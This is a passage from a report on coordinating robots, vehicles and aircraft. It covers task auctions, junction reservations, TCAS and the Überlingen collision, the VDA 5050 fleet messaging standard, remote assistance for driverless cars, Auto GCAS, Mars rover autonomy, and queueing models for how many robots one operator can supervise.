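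The robots repeat both phases until the lists stop changing. In the example, suppose each score is 20 minus the cost and each bundle holds one task. Both robots choose A first, robot 1 with a score of 16 and robot 2 with a score of 15. After they exchange lists, robot 2 gives up A and takes B for a score of 8. Without an auctioneer, the robots have reached the same assignment as the auctioneer did, with a total score of 24 when the best assignment would score 29.

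Choi and colleagues proved that the total score is at least half the best possible, provided that a task never becomes more valuable to a robot because of other tasks the robot has taken on. Under that condition, the loss on a particular day could be anywhere from zero to half the best possible score.

### Reserving space

Robots that have divided up their tasks can still end up in the same doorway at the same time. A reservation system prevents this by giving each patch of floor or road to one vehicle at a time.

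In 2004, Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a system for coordinating driverless cars at road junctions. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed, lane, size and intended turn to the junction's computer, called the intersection manager. The manager divides the junction into small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the manager confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends a new one. A car may not enter the junction without a confirmed reservation.

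Suppose a car turning left has reserved a tile near the centre from 10.0 to 10.6 seconds after the minute. A second car going straight on would reach that tile at 10.4 seconds, so the manager rejects its request. The second car slows slightly and sends a new request to arrive a second later, which the manager accepts, so neither car needs to stop. Dresner and Stone developed the system mainly in simulation, where every car could be driverless. Pedestrians and human drivers don't send reservation requests, so a real junction would still need signals or some other way to accommodate them.

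Warehouse software applies the same idea to whole routes. It divides the floor into cells and time into steps, and no two robots may occupy the same cell at the same step. Two robots also may not swap neighbouring cells, because they would collide. In prioritised planning, the robots plan one after another, and each treats a cell as blocked at any step for which another robot has already reserved it. This is fast, but some planning orders can give worse results than others.

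Suppose robots X and Y would both reach a crossing at step 3. X could wait one step without delaying any other robot, but Y has another robot close behind it and would have to take a four-step detour. If X plans first, it keeps the crossing and Y takes the detour. Conflict-based search instead tries barring X from the crossing at step 3, then tries barring Y, and makes X wait because that gives the shorter total travel time. The method can find the set of routes with the lowest total travel time, but the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. Large fleets therefore often use faster approximate methods, or plan only a short way ahead and then replan.

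### Paired advice between aircraft

Aircraft have to resolve some conflicts in less than a minute. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) does this without ground equipment. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigators (BFU), describes the version in use in 2002.

The TCAS computer on each aircraft sends a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. It uses the reply time to calculate each aircraft's distance and a directional antenna to find its bearing. The replies also include altitude. Every second, the computer recalculates the time until each aircraft is at its closest. For a head-on encounter, this is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed, so two aircraft 12.8 kilometres apart and closing at 365 metres a second have about 35 seconds.

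At high altitude, the collision-avoidance system TCAS warns pilots of traffic when it predicts a conflict 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet a minute. The computers on the two aircraft exchange their choices by data link so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". If both computers choose the same direction, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's addresses determines which one changes.

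The computers reach this agreement by themselves, but the pilots have to carry it out. Each crew hears only the advice for its own aircraft, and the advice is safe only if neither crew manoeuvres against it.

### Common formats and readable logs

Robots from different manufacturers can coordinate only if they use the same message format. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), usually called VDA 5050, is a voluntary specification that the German car industry association (VDA) developed with the machinery association VDMA. It covers messages between robots and a central fleet manager, so two robots that meet in an aisle don't negotiate directly.

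An order describes a route as a chain of points, called nodes, and the edges that connect them. Nodes and edges share one sequence of numbers, which must have no gaps. A trip from a shelf around one corner to a packing station has three nodes, numbered 0, 2 and 4, and two edges, numbered 1 and 3. The fleet manager holds the full map and sends each robot only its own part. It releases the route in stages, and the robot may drive only as far as the last released node. As it drives, the robot keeps reporting its state, including the last node it reached, the nodes that remain and any errors.

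VDA (2026) announced in April that version 3.0 now lets robots plan their own detailed routes between these points, subject to zones that the central system defines. Some zones are closed or one-way, and others require permission to enter. Robots can also share their planned paths with the fleet manager so it can still direct traffic.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing its own standard, ISO 21423, for communication between industrial mobile robots and fleet managers. Work began in July 2023 and a final draft followed in May 2026, according to *Robotics*, the project listing from the German standards institute DIN. InOrbit.AI, a software company whose founder sits on the ISO working group, announced in September that it had released what it called the first reference implementation (AZoRobotics, *OpenRobOps Brings Standard-Compliant Fleet Management to the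 Robotics Community*, 2026). Ten companies had earlier taken part in a demonstration, but they were willing partners, so it is weak evidence of how well the standard will work in a busy warehouse.

People can read much of what passes through such systems. VDA 5050 uses JSON, a text format of named values, so an engineer who opens the log can find the order a robot received, the nodes it passed and the error it reported. The list of objectives in Oberacker and colleagues' system records each robot's calculated usefulness for a task and the time and outcome of every attempt, so an engineer could later work out whether a different assignment would have been better. Some systems also display messages live. In Meyer and colleagues' system, the operator's screen showed each rover's status, its communications and the objects it had detected.

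VDA leaves routing, priorities and congestion handling to whoever builds the fleet manager. Its messages can show that one robot waited 40 seconds while another passed, but an engineer would need the fleet manager's internal records to find out why. The messages are also of little use during operation if they arrive too fast to read.

### Lost messages, forged messages and deadlock

A well-designed system loses time when a message goes missing, but stays safe. In Dresner and Stone's junction, a car that never receives its confirmation stays out of the junction, and the tiles reserved for it go unused. VDA 5050 takes a similar approach. The fleet manager and robots send orders and state reports by "best effort", meaning once, without confirming delivery. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives to the last released node, and the fleet manager is responsible for detecting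 the fault. Messages about the connection itself use a more reliable delivery setting.

Lost messages cause more trouble in auctions. If the winning robot never receives its award, no robot does the task. The manager can auction the task again after a time limit, but if the award arrived and only the robot's reply was lost, two robots may end up doing the same job. A swarm that relies on position reports to keep its members apart is even more vulnerable, because if a report is lost, a robot may get no warning of a collision.

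Forged messages can do more damage because they look normal. A false bid of zero could win every task in an auction, and a false reservation could close a junction. VDA 5050 leaves security measures to the configuration of the broker, the server that passes messages between the robots and the fleet manager. If the broker doesn't check who may send orders, any device on the network could give a robot a route. Digital signatures let the receiver confirm who sent a message, but a genuine robot with a faulty distance sensor can still sign and send a wrong position.

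Robots can deadlock even without a fault or an attacker. If two robots enter a single-lane aisle from opposite ends, they meet in the middle and each waits indefinitely for the cell the other occupies, though both are obeying the reservation rules. The fleet manager can prevent this by requiring a robot to reserve the whole aisle before entering, but then much of the aisle stands empty. Alternatively, it can detect when robots are blocking one another and order one to reverse. VDA 5050 makes the fleet manager responsible for resolving deadlocks but doesn't specify how, so two compliant products may perform very differently in a crowded aisle.

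People can also give orders that conflict with the robots' plans. An employee who drives a robot by hand may take it through cells that other robots have reserved. InOrbit's software lets one operator lock a robot during teleoperation so that two sources can't command it at once, but the fleet manager still has to move other robots out of its way.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a conflict of this kind killed 71 people near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev airliner was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under the control of the Zurich air traffic centre.

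BFU reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. The times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, as the Tupolev starts down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
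| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller doesn't hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. He switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the advice, and 12 seconds later the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

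In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot briefly pulled back on the controls, but pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned that TCAS had priority, or that the other aircraft had probably received the opposite advice. The crew couldn't rely on avoiding the Boeing by sight, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres a second.

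The two plans together made both aircraft descend, though either plan would probably have worked alone. The Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the Boeing would have passed safely underneath if the Tupolev had climbed.

The controller was working alone at two workstations and on two radio frequencies, while also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He didn't know that maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar display. Technicians had also taken the main telephone lines out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe spotted the danger and tried to call him 11 times but couldn't get through. Once he noticed that the Tupolev was descending, he turned back to the Airbus.

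According to BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS advice. BFU also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international regulations on TCAS, and the Tupolev's operations manual, which gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. In a passage that FlightGlobal quoted, BFU described TCAS as a last line of defence and said the only procedure allowed after a resolution advisory is to follow it.

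Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide aviation standards, changed its procedures to match in late 2003. Pilots must also never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, is better at reversing its advisories when one crew doesn't comply.

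In 2004 the BFU also recommended sending TCAS advice to controllers automatically. In 2002 a controller learned of the advice only if a pilot reported it by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it and 13 seconds before the collision, and part of their report overlapped with a call from the Airbus on the other frequency.

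## What is gained by leaving people out of routine exchanges

When the Boeing's pilots at Überlingen radioed their TCAS advice to the controller, they were only passing on a message, while the controller chose which aircraft should descend.

Replacing a person who only relays information with a data link saves time and doesn't change the decision. Replacing a person who makes the decision also saves time, but the result then depends on how often the machine decides wrongly compared with the person. A measurement of speed is therefore good evidence for replacing someone who only relays information, but the case for replacing a decision-maker also needs a comparison of error rates.

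### Speed

A car at 30 miles per hour travels 13.4 metres a second, so the delays that driverless-vehicle companies reported to Senator Markey can be converted into distances.

| Company and link | One-way delay | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 1.3–1.9 m |
| Waymo, US centres (median) | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, overseas centres (median) | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
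| Motional, car to operator | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m |

A question and its answer need two trips, which may differ. Motional's link takes 300 milliseconds towards the operator and only 80 back.

Waiting for a person to respond takes much longer than sending the messages over the network. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time between a car's request and the delivery of advice is "a matter of seconds". If that means three seconds, a car moving at about 48 km/h covers 40 metres. The extra 100 milliseconds for Waymo's overseas staff adds 1.3 metres each way. Markey's office treats that difference as a serious risk and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. But the office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance, as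 opposed to remote driving, dangerous.

The companies say their vehicles don't wait for a person in an emergency. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no assistant responds, an Aurora driverless truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo claims that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. By that account, the agent was often too slow to matter, but the car's answer may not have been as good as the one the agent would have given. Waymo could compare the two using its logs, but it declined to give Markey's office even a list of incidents in which remote advice played a part, saying this is confidential.

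Even a fighter pilot in the cockpit can be too slow. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the company developed with the US Air Force's research laboratory and NASA. The software uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If it is, the system rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override the system but doesn't have to do anything.

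Rough arithmetic shows how much height an aircraft would lose while its pilot reacted. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5g pull curves its path with a radius of about a kilometre, and the aircraft loses about another 135 metres before it levels out. A pilot who had fainted wouldn't respond to a warning at all, and one who took two seconds to notice it and respond would lose an extra 200 metres, which is more than the manoeuvre itself needs.

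Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent these crashes. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighters. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two pilots without the system became disoriented and flew their F-16s into the ground or sea in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only begun fitting it.

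The count of saves comes from the system's maker, and each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Comparing crash rates before and after the system was fitted would give stronger evidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that is a developer's estimate. Individual cases are still persuasive. A student with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system began pulling his F-16 out of its dive before he regained consciousness.

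Auto GCAS decides in the pilot's place when the aircraft must act to avoid the ground, and in this case the evidence supports replacing the pilot's judgment. The decision has one right answer, since no pilot wants to hit the ground, and a terrain map makes the danger predictable. Few of the decisions that a robotaxi refers to a person are so clear-cut. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will also install the system.

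### Throughput

A person who must approve every action limits how many actions a group of robots can take. If each approval takes ten seconds, one operator can give at most 360 an hour, however many robots are waiting.

The best-known evidence for this drawback comes from a US military programme, the System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU). According to *SESU*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the programme aimed to let a unit of 200 to 300 soldiers hold off a much larger enemy. DARPA and the Army ran simulated battles in which soldiers commanded swarms of drones and ground robots. In 2020 Breaking Defense reported that an unnamed expert from the programme said at a conference panel that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them".

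The expert said that the robot sends an image of a target, then waits for a person to look at it and press a button. He called this "an eternity at machine speed" and predicted that an army that slowed its software to human speed would lose. *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2020) went further, stating that the interruptions made units lose to others with less human involvement. The Breaking Defense report it summarized contains the prediction but no such result, and it gives no number of battles, loss rates or measured delay.

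A simulation of this kind can show how much a delay hurts performance when the software identifies its targets correctly, but not how often the software would be right on a real battlefield. Breaking Defense notes that the programme relied on a "radically simplified" environment because AI could not yet manage the real one. Suppose a person reviews 100 proposed targets and 5 of them are civilian lorries. The review delays 95 correct shots and prevents 5 attacks on civilians. A simulation without civilian lorries would record only the delay. Neither article says whether SESU's battles included mistakes like these.

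The panel also claimed that people limit the software's tactics to those a person would think of. One Army scientist described watching it discover "very tricky and interesting tactics" on its own. That is plausible, since programs that learn by trial and error have surprised experts at chess and Go. But a program can discover a tactic that works only because the simulation is unrealistic, and a person reviewing its plans might catch that. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to how armies might use such results. He told New Scientist, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that partial human oversight would disappear "almost immediately under the pressure of war".

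The case for leaving people out is stronger in warehouses, because most messages between their robots need no human judgement. A thousand robots that each report their position once a second send 3.6 million messages an hour. No company would employ people to relay them, so there is no realistic human alternative to measure the gain against.

Published figures compare one piece of software with another, rather than with a system that relies on people. In July 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates its warehouse robots, and said it would improve their travel time by 10%. Amazon had about a million robots by then, so even a small improvement would be worth a lot. The figure is Amazon's own, and the implied baseline is its earlier traffic software, which already worked without dispatchers, so the gain comes from better planning. Dresner and Stone compared their reservation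 system for road junctions with traffic lights and stop signs, which don't involve a human relay either.

### Work out of contact

A robot on Mars would hardly move if it waited for a person to direct each step. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. On 19 June 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, a one-day record according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At the average delay, an operator on Earth could have completed only about ten exchanges with the rover in that time.

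Mission staff have always sent Mars rovers plans instead of steering them. Human planners study images of the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover carries out the plan. Perseverance can also find its own way around obstacles between those points. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance did over 90% of its driving autonomously, but the paper's breakdown of 42.3 kilometres by driving mode gives a lower figure.

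| Driving mode | Share of distance | Average speed | Longest in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers around obstacles by itself | 75% | 93 m an hour | 403 m |
| Stops if it detects an obstacle | 0.6% | 91 m an hour | 39 m |
| Follows the path from Earth without checking for obstacles | 23% | 82 m an hour | 93 m |

The 75% figure is safer to use because it has a stated definition. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* repeats the 90% figure and compares it with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004.

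The main gain is that the rover drives farther on each plan. Perseverance moved only about 12% faster when it avoided obstacles by itself than when it followed a path blindly, but its longest autonomous drive was more than four times as long. Planners choose the mode to suit the ground, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) reports that the rover crossed a boulder field in about a third of the time that earlier rovers would have needed. That figure is an estimate, because no earlier rover crossed the same field.

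NASA explains that the uncertainty in Perseverance's estimated position grew the further it drove. By 2026 this uncertainty, rather than obstacles, largely determined how far the rover could go without instructions. The team therefore had the rover match its own pictures against a map made from orbit. The processor that does this isn't protected against radiation, and its memory contains at least 46 unreliable bits, so Perseverance repeats the calculation and accepts a position only when two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In the system's first full use, in February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two matched. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that by 11 October the rover had covered 45.22 kilometres, the longest distance any vehicle has driven on another world.

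People still decide what to do when a rule stops making sense. In late 2024, Perseverance reached ground so featureless that its cameras could not track the rover's motion, and its fault protection ended two drives. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement of the rover's motion every 20 metres. They reasoned that the ground was firm and the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance. The software could detect the failed measurements, but engineers decided the risk was worth taking.

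In an experiment in December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave some of the planners' work to Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards and choose the waypoints. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the rover then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

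The signal delay didn't require having Claude plan the routes, since it did so on Earth, where human planners normally work. Using Claude could save those planners time, but JPL published only the lengths of the drives, with no comparison to the routes its own planners would have drawn or the hours they would have spent. Two successful drives, both checked in advance, show that the method can work.

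### Crashes

Waymo makes the strongest safety claim for driverless cars. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, it said that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The letter doesn't give the number of crashes or a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well).

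The interval matters because serious crashes are rare. Suppose Waymo's cars had 3 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 30. That is a 90% reduction, but a count as small as 3 could easily have been higher or lower by chance. A standard 95% interval for the underlying number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 71%, which would still be a large improvement, to 98%.

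An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), did publish its intervals. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries (interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (interval 87% to 99%). The study drew its human benchmark mainly from police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, and adjusted it for unreported crashes. The study was peer-reviewed, but every author worked for Waymo.

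Waymo employees also co-wrote a 2024 study with researchers at the insurer Swiss Re. It used a different measure, liability claims, which don't depend on whether the police wrote a report. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 2 claims for bodily injury, where human drivers would have had about 26. Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment than the average car.

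None of these distances is long enough to settle the question of deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out the requirement in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If fatal crashes occur at random with a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

P = e^(−λn)

Americans then suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, average human drivers would have a one-in-four chance of causing no deaths over 127 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring that chance down to 5%. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has likewise objected that driverless cars have driven too few miles to support claims that they already save lives.

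A more basic limit is that these studies compare a human driver, who may be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, with a car that has many sensors, a restricted operating domain and remote assistants on call. There is good evidence that the whole arrangement has fewer injury crashes, probably in part because it prevents drunk driving. Finding out whether the remote assistants could also be removed would require comparing the same cars with and without them, on cases hard enough to prompt a request. An assistant can make a decision worse, as when wrong advice led a Waymo car past a school bus, but nobody outside the companies knows how often assistants improve one.

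### Labour

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the driving labour it saves. It has about 70 assistants on duty around the clock, which adds up to 11,760 hours a week. Its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride takes less than two minutes of an assistant's time on average, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars drive over 4 million miles a week. If they average 15 miles per hour in city traffic, human drivers would need about 267,000 hours to cover that distance, 23 times as many as the assistants work. At an average of 20 miles per hour, they would need 17 times as many.

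That saves a lot of driving, but a taxi driver also cleans the car, refuels it and notices when a tyre is flat. Waymo's letter lists the people who now do such work, including mechanics, electricians, depot security staff and workers who prepare cars for passengers. It describes the remote assistants as a relatively small part of the staff supporting the fleet. The letter doesn't give the total hours these staff work, so readers can't calculate the net saving in labour.

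About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines, where wages are much lower than in the United States, so part of any saving may come from lower pay. Aurora keeps its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania, where they work 12-hour day or night shifts. It has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, to answer requests from trucks.

Taking people out of a vehicle may save no labour. Breaking Defense reported in 2020 that each of the Army's experimental robotic combat vehicles still needed a driver and a gunner, who were safer because they sat somewhere else. Perseverance's operations team has included up to 60 engineers for a single rover, and autonomy has mainly let the rover cover more ground.

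Waymo says better software has "materially reduced" the number of requests for help per mile. It expects its staffing to change as the rate falls, and treats the ratio of assistants to cars as a trade secret.

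## How many robots one person can supervise

The number of cars one Waymo assistant can support depends on how long a car drives between requests and how long each request takes to answer. Researchers use the same two times to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise while each keeps performing acceptably.

### Fan-out and neglect time

In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed measuring a robot's neglect time. This is how long it can work unattended before its performance falls below an accepted level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend to get it working well again. If NT and IT stand for these two times, fan-out is

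FO = (NT + IT) / IT

Each robot's cycle consists of the time it works alone (neglect time, NT) and the time it needs the operator's attention (interaction time, IT). A grocery robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a ten-minute cycle, so one operator can supervise ten of them, a fan-out of 10. If busier streets cut the neglect time to four minutes, fan-out falls to 5. If the neglect time stays at nine minutes and a better screen halves the interaction time to 30 seconds, fan-out rises to 19.

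Ten is an upper bound, because it assumes that the robots need help one after another at exact one-minute intervals. If both times instead vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution that queueing models usually assume, a robot waits about two minutes for attention on average, because several robots sometimes need the operator at once. The operator is still idle 17% of the time. Each robot works 75% of the time, compared with 90% under the perfect schedule.

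Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the average waiting time, WT, to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With no waiting, this gives the same answer as the original. An average wait of one minute cuts the estimate for the grocery robots from 10 to 5.5. Robots wait while the operator helps other robots, works out what is going on, or fails to notice that they need help. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drones, including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. In a highly automated version where the operator handled only exceptions, including the waits still lowered it by 36%.

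### Requests as a queue

Large fleets usually have a shared team of operators rather than assigning each robot to one person. The robots send requests to the team, and whoever is free answers. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, each robot makes one request an hour (the call rate D × e from earlier), and each request takes 90 seconds. That comes to 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 operators constantly busy.

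A team of exactly 25 would fall behind, because requests arrive in bunches and time lost in a quiet minute can't be recovered. Thirty operators can clear 1,200 requests an hour, which leaves some slack. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how much waiting remains in such a system while studying telephone exchanges in the 1910s. His formula, now called Erlang C, gives the probability that a new request finds every operator busy:

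C = A / (A + Σ aᵏ/k!), with k running from 0 to c − 1, and A = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

Here c is the number of operators and a is the load, 25 in this example. If s is the average time a request takes, the average wait is

W = C × s / (c − a)

| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 70 seconds |
| 28 | 46% | 14 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 4.5 seconds |
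| 35 | 4% | 0.4 seconds |

With 30 operators, three-quarters of requests get an immediate answer, and the rest wait 18 seconds on average. Removing four people makes the average wait about 16 times as long. A company that trims its team may therefore see little change at first, then a sharp rise in delays.

Now suppose one event triples demand to 3,000 requests an hour. The team still clears only 1,200, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour, or 30 a minute. Erlang C no longer applies, because there is no stable average wait when requests arrive faster than the team can clear them.

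The growth eventually slows if robots stand still while they wait, because a waiting robot makes no new requests. It stops when about 600 robots are waiting or getting help. The other 400 then generate 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the team can handle, and a robot joining the queue waits nearly half an hour. If the event ended after an hour, the team would need more than another hour to clear the queue. The team would have needed at least 75 operators to keep up with the full 3,000 requests an hour.

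### Why pooling depends on independence

Suppose the 1,000 robots work in ten cities, and each city has its own team of three operators. By the same formula, the average wait would be 126 seconds. Combining the teams would reduce it to 4.5 seconds with the same 30 people, because an operator whose city has no requests waiting could answer one from another city.

This works because one robot's trouble is normally unrelated to another's. Each robot in the example needs help 2.5% of the time, so an average of 25 need it at any moment. If they need it independently, the standard deviation is about 5, and the total stays between 20 and 30 most of the time.

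If the requests are correlated, the total varies much more. For n robots, its variance is

nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)r]

where σ² is the variance for one robot and r is the correlation between any two. With 1,000 robots, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 5 to about 16. The average load is still 25, but demand now often exceeds what 30 operators can handle. Adding more robots to the pool no longer evens out the demand, because they tend to need help at the same time.

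Pooling operators can still help when a problem is limited to one city. If a storm stops the robots there, operators who normally serve the other nine cities can take some of the extra requests. But they have little time to spare if a software fault causes robots in every city to request help.

### Cars merging on to freeways

Published studies rarely use real traffic data to work out how many supervisors a fleet needs. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) did so for one difficult manoeuvre, merging, in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. Their 24-hour simulation covered 1,097 places where cars have to merge and approximately reproduced the vehicle counts from freeway sensors in three Californian counties on Wednesday 1 August 2018.

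A driverless car in the simulation needed a remote supervisor if it and a vehicle in the lane it was joining could both reach the merge point within five seconds. The researchers calculated how far a vehicle could travel in that time from its speed v and maximum acceleration a:

d = vt + ½at²

A car travelling at 25 metres per second that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared could reach any point within 150 metres in five seconds. The supervisor did not have to watch a car merging on to an empty road.

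These are the results for Los Angeles County, where the driverless cars neither communicated with one another nor made room for merging cars.

| Driverless share of traffic | Peak number of supervisors | Average number | Peak with one supervisor per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 8.1 | 5,067 |
| 50% | 48 | 16.2 | 10,181 |
| 75% | 67 | 24.2 | 15,329 |

The team is more than 99% smaller than one with a supervisor for every car. The reduction looks large because a supervisor for every car would mean watching every minute of freeway driving. Hickert and colleagues also compared their results with a team that watched every merge. When the cars shared their intended paths and changed lanes to make room, they needed 34% to 73% fewer supervisors than that team.

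At a 25% driverless share, peak demand for operators was four times the average. A team large enough to meet that peak would therefore be idle, on average, for three-quarters of the day.

A car about to merge can't wait in a queue, so the study used a different formula from Erlang C. Erlang B gives the probability that no supervisor is free, assuming the car then merges unsupervised:

P = (aᶜ/c!) / Σ aᵏ/k!, with k running from 0 to c

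With the load of 25 from the earlier example, 30 supervisors would miss 5% of merges. It would take 36 supervisors to miss less than 1%, and 45 to miss less than 0.01%. Hickert and colleagues found that one team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and that the difference grew as the required reliability increased.

The simulation covers one ordinary weekday. It omits unusual days, breaks and the time people need between tasks, which the researchers left to future work. It also counts a merge as supervised once a person is assigned to it, so it can't measure how many crashes that person would prevent.

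### One commander and a hundred robots

A military swarm can have a much higher fan-out because one order can direct many robots. Suppose an operator spends a minute giving a task to a group of 20 robots, which then work for nine minutes. Under the formula, the operator can supervise ten groups, or 200 robots, as long as every group stays together and no robot needs individual help.

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker reported on its final exercise in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). One person commanded about 100 ground and air robots at a US Army training site using CCAST, the swarm system that relied on central access points. The commander chose and adjusted a prepared tactic, and the software assigned robots to carry it out.

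Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that combined five components. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions. This is good evidence that a trained person can run such a swarm for the length of an exercise. It is weaker evidence for a working limit of 100, because the commander belonged to the team that developed the system and was already overloaded at times. A robotaxi company would also need its staff to cope for whole shifts, every day.

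Laboratory experiments on swarm size in 2026 tested 34 participants only on monitoring, so they can't show how many robots one person could handle while also choosing tactics, giving orders and dealing with breakdowns.

### What companies disclose about staffing

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or 43 cars per assistant. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), an article in a Swedish trade magazine, gives the same figure and compares it with those of two Chinese companies. WeRide reported 40 cars per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony AI had 20. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still had three cars per operator.

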